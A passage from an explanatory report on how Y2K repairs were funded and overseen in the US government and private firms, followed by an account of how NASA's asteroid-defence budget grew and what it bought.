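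Conservative Republicans accepted that agencies needed the money but objected to calling it emergency spending. One of them argued in Route Fifty's *House lawmakers feud over date code monies* (1998) that if the emergency was so dire, Congress should find the money elsewhere. Others feared creating a "slush fund". They had a fair point, since the deadline had been known well in advance. Lew replied, in a letter quoted in Nextgov's *White House* (1998), that agencies would keep discovering "unanticipated requirements" and would need money for them quickly.

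House leaders sided with the conservatives, a decision Livingston called an "edict that was decreed" in Government Executive's *Conservatives prevail on emergency funding* (1998). The House removed the money from its bills in July. Its appropriators then did not know where to find $4 billion of cuts, according to Route Fifty's *Emergency funding for 2000 remains uncertain* (1998), and an industry lobbyist complained that the argument was slowing repairs.

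The Senate broke the deadlock when Ted Stevens, the Alaska Republican who chaired its Appropriations Committee, proposed an emergency fund of $3.25 billion. Robert Bennett later recalled that John Koskinen had telephoned to say that the White House had not known the proposal was coming but that it was a really good idea. In October 1998 Congress approved $3.35 billion to last until September 2001, with $1.1 billion for defence and $2.25 billion for other agencies.

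### Where the emergency money went

OMB distributed the civilian share. An agency had to show that the money was for Y2K and would fix the problem in the most cost-effective way. It also had to show that it had not foreseen the need in its existing plans, that it could not pay from that year's budget, and that it had no unspent emergency money to use first. OMB then notified Congress and waited 15 days before releasing the money. It withdrew one grant of about $14 million to the Energy Department after the House Appropriations Committee objected.

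By May 1999 OMB had released about $1.7 billion to 39 civilian agencies and the District of Columbia. The Treasury received $602 million and the Marine Mammal Commission $38,000. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) broke the spending down by purpose.

| Planned use of civilian emergency money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Repairing, testing and installing systems | $720 million |
| Mainly new personal computers and network equipment | $655 million |
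| Outreach to others | $137 million |
| Independent checks on the repairs | $98 million |
| Contingency planning | $77 million |
| Embedded systems | $36 million |

Agencies spent about 2 percent of the money on embedded systems, which had caused the most alarm, and more than a third on new office equipment. Some old computers could not be fixed, and agencies judged others too obsolete to be worth upgrading. Lew acknowledged that a new computer system solved the date problem and also gave an agency equipment it needed anyway.

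The conservatives' fear of a slush fund was partly justified. At Congress's direction, OMB used about $590 million of the emergency fund for work already in the president's regular 1999 budget. GAO found that some of this work was unrelated to Y2K. OMB later listed about $144 million of emergency money that had gone to the Transportation and Treasury departments for other purposes. But the abuse was small compared with the total, and in December 1999 the civilian fund still had $246 million unclaimed.

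The government had by then released about $3.1 billion from the fund, so ordinary budgets must have covered at least $5.2 billion of the total. The repairs also delayed other government work, and no estimate includes those delays. The agency that ran Medicare put off all or part of seven changes that Congress had ordered in 1997. The tax service warned that 28 provisions of a reform bill could interfere with its repairs, and Congress delayed 13 of them.

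### Keeping watch on the agencies

From May 1997, agencies had to report to OMB every three months on their costs and on how many of their mission-critical systems were ready. Agencies could not do their main work without these systems and were supposed to fix them first. Stephen Horn, a California Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on government management, gave agencies letter grades for their progress. In June 1999 he gave the whole government a B-minus (Saldarini, 1999, *OMB says Y2K cost estimate now tops $8 billion*).

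This system was weak because agencies reported on their own progress. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem compared self-reporting, which was standard in both business and government, to letting students grade their own tests. Clinton had set 31 March 1999 as the deadline for every federal agency to be ready, and on that day officials reported that 93 percent of critical systems were. In June Lew told the Senate that the figure was 93 percent. Bennett asked whether there had been any progress since March, and Lew explained that the March figure was an estimate.

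The list of critical systems also shrank, from 8,562 in September 1997, according to Route Fifty's *OMB cracks 2000 whip, might suspend IT funds* (1997), to 6,175 in December 1999. Agencies had retired some of the dropped systems and probably reclassified others, which would have made the share that was ready look better. Stevens worried that people in Washington and people in rural Alaska had different ideas of what was critical. When he asked, Lew could not say how much of the money had gone to systems that were not on the list.

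In March 1999, following a GAO recommendation, OMB began to check whole programmes as well as computers. It chose 42, including Medicare and food stamps, and soon added another. For each, one agency had to show that the programme worked from end to end. This was a better test because states ran ten of the programmes, and a benefit payment could fail even if every federal computer worked.

GAO was the main outside check on agencies' repairs. It put Y2K on its list of high-risk problems in February 1997, published guides to repair and testing, and had issued more than 100 reports and statements by mid-1999. It had less success in finding out what agencies had spent. Of the 24 largest, only seven said that their figures for 1996 to 1998 were actual costs, and nine had not tracked Y2K costs separately. The Interior Department said that nobody had ever required it to. The federal total of $8.5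 billion is therefore partly an estimate.

Clinton ordered an Information Coordination Center to be set up for the date change, where about 175 to 200 people collected reports from government and industry. It ran around the clock from 30 December 1999 to 3 January 2000, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). Staff rated each part of the economy green, yellow or red. Stevens had asked which agency would step in, as the Federal Emergency Management Agency does after a hurricane. Lew replied that the centre would gather information and that each department would deal with failures in its own field, because no single agency had the expertise for all of them.

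### Asking for money without a forecast

In February 1999, four months after Congress had created the fund, Bennett's committee admitted that it still could not determine how extensive the disruption would be. Officials therefore could not justify the spending by describing the failures it would prevent. At the June hearing, Bennett said that some people compared questioning Y2K spending to questioning how much water a firefighter uses, and he agreed up to a point. The comparison is imperfect because a firefighter can see the fire. Bennett's more candid reason was that he did not want anyone to trace a failure to a lack of money and accuse Congress of being "complicit" in it. That reason applies even if failure is very unlikely, so it could justify almost any sum.

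Lew told the senators that he expected minor disruptions in federal systems but no disasters, and compared contingency plans to a good insurance policy. He could not yet say what the plans would cost to carry out, because many agencies had missed the 15 June deadline for submitting them. He proposed to review the plans and return to Congress if the reserve was too small.

The fund's design was a better argument for it than the speeches were. OMB released the money in stages as agencies found faults and could leave some of it unspent, so Congress did not have to know in 1998 what would fail. But the deadline left little time to learn. Bennett said time was scarcer than money and praised Stevens for refusing to "wait and see".

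In International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999), Koskinen assured the House that the country's basic infrastructure was ready, but said that "not every system will be fixed". Officials had good reason to avoid alarming the public. Some agencies had considered paying January benefits in December in case their computers failed. Lew generally ruled this out, partly because it would mean reprogramming newly repaired systems, and partly because people might conclude that the government expected to fail and rush to withdraw cash.

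### Paying for other people's neglect

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the cost. A fund for unfinished Y2K work was bound to create some, because the agencies that had done the least could ask for the most. The Social Security Administration had started repairs in 1989. Its first cost estimate was $33 million and its last was $40 million, and it does not appear among the agencies that received emergency money. Health and Human Services, whose estimate had risen almost ninefold, received $324 million. The Treasury eventually received $651 million.

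This comparison is a little unfair, because Social Security's total leaves out whatever it spent before fiscal 1996 and GAO thought the tax service's job was unprecedented. Still, one of OMB's own tests rewarded poor planning. The need had to be unforeseen, so an agency failed the test if it had foreseen a cost and budgeted for it.

The US government limited the damage mainly by making agencies pay for repairs first. Until fiscal 1999, agencies covered every cost increase from their own budgets, and having to give up other projects was a real penalty. In 1997 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also warned that it might suspend money for computer projects at agencies that were falling behind. The threat would have been hard to carry very far, because a failure at Medicare would have hurt patients. Public grades were probably the more useful sanction, because they embarrassed an agency's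 managers without putting its services at risk.

The other safeguard limited whose systems the government would fix. Stevens wanted officials to have the power to help outside bodies whose failures might affect federal services. Lew was reluctant. He said that if a telephone network failed, the government's duty was to make sure its own agencies could still communicate, and others were responsible for restoring the network. Private firms, which were already under pressure from customers and regulators, could expect loans and advice at most.

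This limit had exceptions. The federal government routinely paid part of the states' costs for running federal programmes, and the Labor Department asked for $274,000 to design a backup system in case a state could not pay unemployment benefits. The District of Columbia, which started its repairs late, received about $129 million in federal money. In September 1999 GAO testified that the city could not reliably track its Y2K costs.

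### Canada, Britain and Russia

Canada put much more weight on coping with failures. Its armed forces allocated $400 million to Operation Abacus, a plan to protect government computers and keep order if systems failed. They opened a headquarters in Ottawa in February 1999, linked it to five regional centres, and mobilised more than 10,000 troops to restore vital services and patrol against looters. The Pentagon planned to spend about $262 million of its emergency money on contingency planning, although the United States had about nine times as many people. (The two sums are not strictly comparable, since the Canadian one also covered work on computers.)

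Britain's Action 2000 campaign relied on warnings and advice, but the country's preparations were not necessarily cheap. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted that some analysts thought Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per head as the United States. Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* put American spending at $365 per head. At that rate, Britain's public and private spending would have totalled about $21 billion.

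Most analysts agreed that Russia, Italy and Spain had spent less per head. In August 1999 the American embassy in Moscow learned that the Russian defence ministry was skipping line-by-line checks of its programs because it had run out of time, according to Nextgov's *Was Y2K doom-and-gloom hype?* (2000). Elsewhere, organisations that started late turned their computers' clocks back, or switched to manual operation and brought in extra staff for New Year's Eve. Turning back the clock was the cheapest of these methods, but it only postponed the repair.

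### What the whole effort cost

Nobody knows how much the world spent, and the best-known estimates are far apart.

| Source | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made in 1996 | up to $300 billion | up to $600 billion |
| Commerce Department | about $100 billion | |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion | |
| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | | $500 billion |

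The 1996 forecasts came partly from firms that sold technology advice, and were made before better tools had cut the price of repairs. The later estimates differ mainly because there was no agreed way of counting costs. The Commerce Department's estimate covered spending from 1995 to 2001, including the cost of clearing up after the date change, and much of the work was paid for from ordinary computer budgets and never recorded separately. If some of the 24 largest federal agencies could not track their costs even with auditors watching, thousands of private firms probably did no better.

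Replacements are the hardest item to count. Suppose a company planned to buy a $10 million accounting system in 2001 but bought it in 1999 to avoid the bug. One analyst might count the whole $10 million, while another might count only the interest lost by spending it two years early, about $1 million at 5 percent. OMB left out replacements that agencies would have made anyway, but each agency had to judge which those were.

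Estimates of world spending also depend on the American share of the world's computing. GAO put that share at close to half of all computer capacity, and Bennett's committee put it at a quarter of computer assets. If other countries had spent as much per computer as the United States, the Commerce Department's estimate of $100 billion in American spending would imply a world total of about $200 billion using GAO's figure and $400 billion using the committee's.

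## Why firms paid for Y2K repairs

The federal government paid less than a tenth of the $100 billion that Americans spent on Y2K, and private firms paid most of the rest. Analysts at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimated that from 1998 to 2000 firms would spend $50 billion, the federal government $10 billion, and state and local governments $5 billion. They thought the figure for firms was probably too low. These estimates and most of the figures below come from Brown and Campbell's study for the Commerce Department. The figure for Bell Atlantic, a regional telephone company, comes from Nextgov.

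| Who spent it | Y2K spending |
|---|---|
| Bell Atlantic | nearly $400 million |
| Individual firms such as General Motors and Procter & Gamble | $600 million |
| The airline industry | $2.3 billion |
| American banks | more than $9 billion |
| The 500 largest American companies | more than $35 billion |

No general law required firms to repair their computers, and the government did not pay them to do it. Commerce Secretary William Daley said in Government Executive that firms made the repairs because "the potential cost of not doing anything was far greater". That was true of many firms, but how much a firm stood to lose depended on its competitors, customers and regulators.

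### Three kinds of market

In a highly competitive market, a firm can't raise its prices to cover repairs unless its rivals' costs rise too, so the money comes out of profits or other investments. A firm that skips the repairs gains an advantage over a rival that paid if it gets through the new year unharmed, but it may lose its customers for good if its systems fail. Brown and Campbell expected most such firms to spend enough to avoid ruin and to accept some smaller failures. Profitable firms with good reputations would spend more, and a firm in financial trouble would probably pay its creditors first and take the risk.

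Competition discourages waste, but it doesn't make a firm consider the harm its failure would do to others. Suppose a repair costs $1 million. Without it, there is a 15 percent chance of a failure that would cost the firm $5 million and its customers and suppliers another $10 million. Waiting costs the firm $750,000 on average, which is less than the repair, so it waits. The repair should still go ahead, because waiting costs the firm, its customers and its suppliers a combined $2.25 million on average.

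Where a few large firms share a market, each can charge customers for its repairs if the others do the same. Suppose three firms make the same product. If all three spend about the same on repairs, their customers pay most of the bill. If only one pays for repairs, it may recover none of the money. If only one refuses and its systems fail, its reputation suffers. If none of them makes repairs and all their systems fail, the product becomes scarce and its price rises, which makes up for part of their losses.

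Each firm therefore benefits from copying the others, and in many industries they all follow the largest. A whole industry can then spend too much or too little, with no rival doing anything different that would reveal the mistake. Brown and Campbell wanted the public to watch these industries closely.

Utilities and local telephone companies have little or no competition, and a regulator usually controls their prices. The regulator may let a utility charge customers for repairs but not for the cost of a failure. Its managers also have careers to protect. Brown and Campbell concluded that such firms had large incentives to "fix everything". A firm with every reason to repair and little reason to economise will probably spend too much, though Brown and Campbell did not call this overspending. They expected monopolies in badly governed countries, chiefly those of the former Soviet Union, to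 have weak incentives to make repairs, because a monopoly there could fail without anyone taking the blame. China dealt with this problem by threatening managers with tough sanctions if their organisations suffered Y2K failures.

Bell Atlantic fits this account fairly well. Telephone networks use relatively few dates, and the bug was more likely to disrupt the timing and billing of calls than the calls themselves. Bell Atlantic still spent nearly $400 million. After the date change, Paul Lacouture, who ran its network services, denied that the concern had been hype, telling Nextgov that tests had found "some serious issues that needed to be corrected". He had an interest in defending the spending, but he may well have been right, since a company that can pass on its costs will fix both serious and trivial faults.

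By November 1999 the best-prepared industries were energy, finance, telecommunications and transport, where regulators are active and large firms are common. Brown and Campbell would have predicted this, but it supports their theory only modestly, because these industries also depended heavily on computers and would have had good reason to spend more in any kind of market.

### Customers, suppliers and examiners

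Publicity made failure more expensive. If the firm in the earlier example expects newspaper coverage of a failure to cost it another $3 million in business, its average cost of waiting rises from $750,000 to $1.2 million, and the repair becomes worthwhile. Brown and Campbell thought that attention from officials, trade associations, consultants and reporters led large firms, as well as small banks and utilities, to spend more than they otherwise would have.

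Firms also had to worry about their suppliers. Ford found, after extensive analysis, that the chips in its cars had no hidden date faults. Carmakers still spent hundreds of millions of dollars, because building and selling a car depends on so many linked systems that several small errors at once could stop the whole process. A few buyers could punish suppliers directly, as Visa did when it threatened to fine banks over their card terminals, but most could only send questionnaires and threaten to buy elsewhere.

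Suppliers' answers were unreliable. In a survey presented to the Senate in July 1999, 22 percent of firms thought they were in better shape than their lawyers allowed them to say. Brown and Campbell pointed out that this caution led customers to prepare unnecessarily. They also suspected that other firms claimed more confidence than the facts justified because those firms knew people were watching. These problems help explain why the gas pipeline company Sonat stopped relying on suppliers' letters.

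Joint testing gave better evidence. In March and April 1999, about 400 brokerage firms joined the stock exchanges and other financial bodies in a trial run of the date change. According to the SEC (1999), the trial produced more than 250,000 results and only four Y2K errors, which the firms fixed quickly.

Banks had to satisfy examiners as well as customers. Regulators usually required financial firms to have outsiders check their readiness, while most other firms reported on themselves. Among the 500 large companies in a leading share index, financial firms spent more than any other sector, about $6 billion. It is hard to say how much of this spending was due to the examiners. Banks would have spent heavily anyway, because their old records were full of dates and customers who lost confidence could withdraw their money.

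### What companies had to tell investors

The SEC, the stock market regulator, could not order most companies to repair their computers, but it could make them tell investors about the problem. Its staff began reminding companies to do so in 1997. In the first four months of that year, only 10 percent of annual reports contained the phrase "Year 2000". After the staff issued guidance in October, the phrase appeared in 25 percent of quarterly reports, and after they tightened the guidance in January 1998, it appeared in 70 percent of annual reports. But when the staff read the filings of 1,023 companies, they found that many gave investors much less detail than the staff expected.

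The SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998) made the rules much stricter that August, and the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, wrote to executives of more than 9,000 companies about them. A company had to report on Y2K if it had not finished assessing the problem, or if the consequences would be material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. It had to judge those consequences on a "gross" basis, as though it were making no repairs. A company planning to spend $2 million to avoid a $50 million loss had to base its judgment on the $50 million.

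A company without clear evidence that it was ready also had to assume that its important suppliers and customers would fail unless they had assured it in writing that they would be ready. This gave companies another reason to send them questionnaires. The SEC recognised that if one large telephone company warned of an interruption, many other companies might have to warn their own investors.

Each report had to cover how ready the company was, what the work would cost, how the company would cope if the work failed, and its "most reasonably likely worst case". Having to publish the answers gave managers a good reason to find them out. But companies could publish a weakness without repairing it, and some preferred to risk a fine rather than comply.

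The SEC had more power over brokers. In July 1998 it required all but the smallest to report their Y2K progress on a special form that included a tick-box questionnaire (SEC 1998). In October it charged 37 firms with failing to file all or part of the form (SEC 1998). Nineteen settled for a total of $235,000, and the brokers' own regulatory body took action against 59 more.

These fines were for missing paperwork, and most of the firms were tiny. InvestmentNews' *Fed Computer Rules May Punch Little Guys* reported that Mr Hinzman's firm, Allegheny, had to pay $5,000, about a quarter of his annual income. He said he had asked the SEC for help with the questions but got none.

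In 1999 the SEC went further and proposed to close any broker that was not ready by mid-October. Under the later timetable, firms that missed a target date of 31 August had to show how they would be ready by 15 November. The SEC reported that 24 of the more than 8,000 brokers and several hundred firms that keep share registers missed the August date, and that all 24 later certified they were ready. The threat of closure was probably more persuasive than a $5,000 fine, but brokers trade with one another every day, so they already had strong reasons to be ready.

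### Auditors and insurers

The SEC also wanted independent accountants to vouch for brokers' reports. The Investment Company Institute (1998), which represents mutual funds, objected that many firms would need this service within the same 90 days and doubted there were enough qualified accountants. The accountants' professional body, working with the SEC's staff, later produced guidance for a limited check in which the accountant carries out an agreed list of procedures and reports the results.

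Auditors may have done more through their ordinary work. In the blog post *Comparing Y2K and Climate Change*, Harihareswara (2019) surveyed published research on what made institutions act and concluded that auditors, insurers and industry groups had been crucial. Auditors prompted a good deal of disclosure without public demand, often because insurers required an audit. Harihareswara also noted that managers had to be convinced that their computer departments were not exaggerating the danger to gain influence. The survey took only a few hours, so it is best treated as a guide to the research.

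There is little direct evidence about insurers. The SEC let a company subtract insurance payments when judging whether its Y2K risk was material, but only if it had a Y2K-specific policy that covered every risk. A company with ordinary business insurance therefore still had to report its whole potential loss. Insurers also had an obvious reason to ask questions, since everyone knew when claims would begin.

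### Lawsuits and two laws

Lawyers expected an enormous number of lawsuits, and some forecasts put the total liability as high as $1 trillion, ten times what Americans spent on repairs. Fear of being sued gave suppliers a good reason to fix their products, but it also discouraged them from sharing their test results. Some specialists avoided Y2K work in case a client sued them over a fault they had missed.

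Congress first addressed companies' silence about Y2K. Its *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), which President Clinton signed on 19 October 1998, protected companies that shared what they knew. Clinton's *Statement on House Action on Year 2000 Information and Readiness Legislation* (1998) described the purpose as providing "limited liability protections for sharing information" while still protecting consumers from misleading statements.

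If a manufacturer published a notice, labelled as a Y2K disclosure, admitting that one of its valve controllers would fail in 2000, a customer who sued could not normally use the notice to prove that the controller was faulty. If the manufacturer had wrongly announced that the controller would work, a customer suing over that statement needed clear and convincing evidence that it was important and that the manufacturer knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless. A company that passed on someone else's test results was protected if it made clear that it had not checked them.

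The Act also let competitors work together on repairs until July 2001 without breaking antitrust law, provided they did not fix prices, divide markets or boycott anyone. Government agencies could collect Y2K information and promise that it would not be used in court. The protections did not cover reports filed with the SEC or sales pitches to consumers, and they did not stop regulators from enforcing the law.

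Brown and Campbell wrote that industry leaders praised the Act highly, but those leaders were the people it protected. The Act also came late, because most companies had aimed to finish their repairs by December 1998. The survey in which 22 percent of firms felt held back by their lawyers reached the Senate nine months after the Act became law, so the Act had not removed firms' legal fears.

The U.S. Congress' *Y2K Act*, which became law on 20 July 1999, set rules for Y2K lawsuits. A customer who wanted to sue for damages first had to send the supplier a letter explaining the fault and the harm. The supplier then had 30 days to reply and another 60 days to carry out any repair it offered. If it ignored the letter or offered nothing, the customer could sue at once.

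The Act also limited how much a customer could collect from a firm. Suppose a court found three firms responsible for a $1 million loss, and one of them was only 10 percent to blame. Under the traditional rule in many states, the customer could collect the whole $1 million from that firm. Under the Act, the firm normally owed only $100,000, unless it had committed fraud or meant to cause harm. This rule did not apply to claims for breach of contract, where courts had to enforce the terms as written. For firms with fewer than 50 employees, punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, could not exceed $250,000 or three times the customer's actual loss, whichever was smaller. None of these limits applied to claims for injury or death.

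Protecting suppliers in this way could have made them careless, but this mattered much less in July 1999 than it would have two years earlier, because most repairs were finished or under way. Contracts still bound suppliers, and the 60 days allowed for repairs helped only firms that could fix their products. The Act also put pressure on customers, who could not recover losses they could reasonably have avoided by using information available to them.

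China had no such rule. According to Brown and Campbell, its government at first suggested that foreign suppliers were responsible for faults in the equipment they had sold, which delayed Chinese firms' own repairs. The government later changed its position, partly because China itself exported a lot of computer equipment.

### Repairs that were also investments

Many firms replaced their old systems instead of repairing them. A large company might have separate programs for orders, stock, payroll and accounts, written in different decades, and could replace them all with one system that shared its data. Such a system would have been useful even without the millennium bug. If a company replaced a system early because of Y2K, the SEC told it to report the full price as a Y2K cost in most cases, so the figures companies published overstate what the bug itself cost.

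The same rule gave researchers unusually good data, because companies do not normally publish what they spend on computers. Anderson, Banker and colleagues (2001), in *Y2K spending by entrepreneurial firms*, examined the idea that Y2K might set off what the economist Joseph Schumpeter called creative destruction, in which new ways of doing business replace old ones. Anderson, Banker and Ravindran (2006), in *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology*, found that among the Fortune 1000, the thousand largest companies in the United States, those that spent more on Y2K were worth more on average. The link was strongest in industries that computers were transforming, where higher spending also went with higher profits later. They found no sign that a company gained less when its rivals also spent heavily.

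This is reasonable evidence that much of the money bought something useful. It is weaker evidence that the spending caused the gains, because well-run companies tend to buy good computer systems and to be worth more for other reasons. Estimates put the link at tens of dollars of market value for each dollar of Y2K spending, far more than a new accounting system could plausibly earn. Tiras, Turner and Wheatley (2008) pointed out in *The Valuation Implications of Future Investments in Information Technology* that other studies of whether investors valued spending on computers had produced mixed results.

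Much of the money bought no new equipment. Some experts thought that testing, which left firms with the same old programs, accounted for up to half the cost of the repairs. The American economy was close to full employment, so Brown and Campbell concluded that Y2K work was taking programmers and money away from investments that would have made firms more productive, though they accepted that early replacements partly made up for this. Some of the new purchases also reduced later ones. In the autumn of 1999 IBM reported that installation of its complex systems had slowed because customers did not want to disturb what they had just tested.

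### Where nobody was pressing

Small firms, schools, health care and local government were the least prepared. Most small firms had no shareholders to inform, attracted no reporters and rarely saw a regulator. Those that sold to the public also had no large customers sending them questionnaires. Schools were unlikely to lose pupils over their payroll software. For many of these organisations, waiting to repair systems until they failed was probably sensible, because the systems were simple.

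Brown and Campbell were fairly relaxed, because they expected any failures to have little effect on anyone else. That is a fair judgement about a shop or a school's accounts, but it is less convincing for hospitals and some small factories. In October 1999 researchers at Texas A&M University surveyed small and medium-sized chemical firms, and 4 percent of respondents saw some potential for a catastrophe at their plants in the worst case. Such firms can endanger their neighbours even if they are too small to attract much attention.

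By August 1999 Gartner, which had warned about Y2K for years, thought small and medium-sized companies had nearly caught up with large ones in their preparations. In a survey of 1,145 North American organisations earlier that year, fewer than one in ten lacked formal testing procedures. The pressure on large firms had probably reached many smaller ones through their customers and software suppliers.

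Asteroid defence has no comparable source of private money. A telephone company whose service fails loses customers to a rival, or must answer to its regulator and perhaps a court. No firm loses customers for failing to stop an asteroid, because the impact would not be its fault and its rivals would have done nothing either. A firm that paid for a search would also protect its rivals as much as itself. Bell Atlantic spent about as much fixing its own date faults as the most expensive asteroid search considered by NASA's 2003 team would have cost. Private donors have paid for some asteroid searches, but no business had a commercial reason to do so.

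## How asteroid defence got its budget and what the money bought

Asteroid defence has depended on governments, mainly on NASA. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money for the search. NASA went on spending about $4 million a year on it until 2010. By 2019 it was spending $157 million a year on planetary defence, although neither the danger nor the case for looking had changed.

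### A target without money

The 2005 law is named after George Brown, the congressman who asked for the first asteroid studies in 1990. It took effect a year after the brief scare over the asteroid Apophis. The law set the target and also made warning of dangerous asteroids one of NASA's official purposes.

The law was an unfunded mandate, which was odd because Congress sets NASA's budget and could have supplied the money. In the years after the law passed, NASA spent less on the search than its headquarters staff spent on travel, according to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019). Casey Dreier is chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, an American group that campaigns for space exploration.

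NASA faced no penalty for falling behind. More than half of the objects were still undiscovered when the deadline passed, and in 2022 Congress told the agency to give priority to a space telescope designed for the search and to report every year until it had found 90 percent of the objects.

The law at least set a target that people could check. In 2025 the NASA Office of Inspector General, which audits the agency, cited the target as an example of a good goal because it includes an amount and a date. The auditors contrasted it with NASA's aim of contributing more to international cooperation, which is too vague for anyone to show that NASA missed it.

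Dreier's figures show how the money arrived. All are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | White House request | NASA's budget for the work | Part spent on DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | 6.4 |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | 16.1 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | 41 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 98 |

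Most of the increase after 2016 went to DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, a spacecraft that NASA crashed into an asteroid in 2022. NASA's spending on the rest of asteroid defence, mainly the search for asteroids, fell from $43.9 million in 2017 to $35 million in 2018 before rising again.

### Dreier's explanation

People already knew in 2005 that a large impact would be a disaster, so Dreier reasons that a new argument can't explain why the money came five years later. Near misses and impacts don't explain it either, because they changed what Congress asked for but didn't raise the budget. The near miss of 1989 led to the studies of 1990, the comet that hit Jupiter in 1994 led to the request for a search plan, and the Apophis scare probably helped bring about the 2005 law. The White House did ask for twice as much money in 2013, the year an asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk, but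 officials had settled the figure before the explosion in February.

He argues that money came when asteroids helped somebody with a different problem. In 2009 a committee reviewing NASA's human spaceflight concluded that Constellation, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon, was unsustainable. The committee suggested other destinations, including a near-Earth asteroid. In its next budget request, the White House proposed cancelling Constellation and spending five times as much on the asteroid search, which it said would find possible "destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". Later in 2010, President Obama told NASA to send people to an asteroid by 2025.

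The same thing happened three years later. NASA wanted to use a robotic spacecraft to drag a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts could visit it. NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid, so it asked to double the search budget to $40 million and gave the mission as one of its reasons.

Congress voted money for DART in 2017 and 2018, before NASA had formally proposed the mission. The Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which would manage DART, was finishing a probe to the Sun and had no other planetary mission of its own to follow it. Dreier thinks this probably explains the sudden interest in Congress.

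The evidence for the human spaceflight link is fairly good, because NASA stated it in its own budget requests. But officials who already wanted a bigger search had good reason to attach it to the president's plans, so the documents may show how they justified the increase rather than why they wanted it. The National Research Council's 2010 report on asteroid defence came out just as the first increase was proposed, and Dreier gives it some of the credit. His account of DART depends on timing, since no member of Congress is on record as wanting the mission to keep a laboratory busy. His story is more credible because he works for a group that campaigns for planetary defence, yet gives campaigners' arguments very little credit.

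NASA dropped the retrieval mission in 2017 without ever sending anyone to an asteroid, but the asteroid search kept its funding. The search budget was $41 million in fiscal 2025, almost exactly what it had been in 2014, although inflation had cut its value by about a quarter. The short-lived plan to send astronauts to an asteroid was therefore enough to raise the search budget for good, but not to keep it growing.

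### NEO Surveyor and the 2023 budget

NEO Surveyor, the space telescope that NASA is building to meet the 2005 target, is a good test of Dreier's argument because it did not serve astronauts or, as far as anyone has shown, a laboratory short of work. Amy Mainzer, an astronomer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, spent many years proposing an earlier version, NEOCam. It competed with scientific missions for a place in NASA's Discovery programme and was never selected.

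SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids* describes how this changed in 2019. The National Academies recommended treating planetary defence as its own category so that it would no longer have to compete as science. NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, had already backed the telescope and said that members of Congress kept asking him about it. Thomas Zurbuchen, NASA's head of science, admitted that he had opposed the mission because it was not science, but had come to see that there was more to consider. Congress then provided the first $35.6 million but did not raise the planetary defence budget to match, so the money had to come out of the rest of the programme.

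For fiscal 2023, the telescope project needed $174.2 million, but NASA asked Congress for only $40 million. According to Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*, the agency's leaders were struggling with the rising cost of their other planetary missions and were reluctant to request the full amount. Congress gave $90 million, more than twice what NASA had asked for and about half of what the telescope needed.

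NASA's behaviour fits Dreier's account well. It requested less than a quarter of the money needed for a mission that did not help with its larger ambitions. Congress's behaviour fits less well. Nobody has linked the extra $50 million to a spaceflight plan or a laboratory's contracts. Several Republicans on the House science committee wrote to NASA that year, accusing it of neglecting the telescope and failing to carry out the 2005 law. They had a partisan reason to criticise, since a Democratic president had appointed NASA's administrator. Still, they were using the law to demand money seventeen years after Congress had passed it without any. That suggests the law was more useful than its first five years implied, although it needed people willing to invoke it.

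Half the money a project needs is also an expensive amount to give it. The table shows how NASA's estimates changed.

| Date of estimate | Total cost | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $500–600 million | Fiscal 2025 at the earliest |
| May 2021 | $896–991 million | February to June 2026 |
| November 2022 | $1,595 million | June 2028 at the latest |

The first estimate was early and may not have covered the same things as the later two. The NASA Office of Inspector General blamed unstable funding for much of the later growth. NASA had also given the project less than the project requested in fiscal 2021. When the money for 2023 fell short, managers kept working on the riskiest parts, the instrument and its detectors, and put off the rest of the spacecraft. They then had to renegotiate two large contracts, which added $136 million. The two-year delay also meant paying the team's salaries for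 two more years. NASA held back $134 million from its 2023 request, and Congress restored some of it, but the estimated total rose by more than $600 million. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, because early estimates for spacecraft tend to be low.

### What the public wanted

Popularity did not decide how much NASA spent on asteroid defence. In the 2023 Pew survey, watching for asteroids led the list of what Americans wanted from NASA. Six in ten made it a top priority, and another 30 percent thought it should be a lower one. The parties differed little, with 64 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans making it a top priority. Pew had found much the same in 2018.

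Popular Science pointed out that sending astronauts to the Moon and Mars came at the bottom of the list. If Dreier is right, NASA's most popular task was funded in 2010 and 2013 because it helped one of its least popular. This is plausible because few people, if any, choose a president over asteroid policy, whereas human spaceflight supports large contracts and many jobs in particular states, so its backers are fewer but press much harder.

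Public support has probably done more to protect the budget than to raise it. At a House hearing in May 2025, while the White House was proposing deep cuts, members of both parties defended the asteroid search. Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* quotes one Democrat, a former NASA official, who asked whether the agency should be spending more.

### What the searches found

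NASA reached its first search goal, for objects more than a kilometre wide, in 2010, twelve years after it began and about two years later than Congress had wanted. At $3 million to $5 million a year, the search cost roughly $50 million in total. NASA's later spending on asteroid defence has not been such good value.

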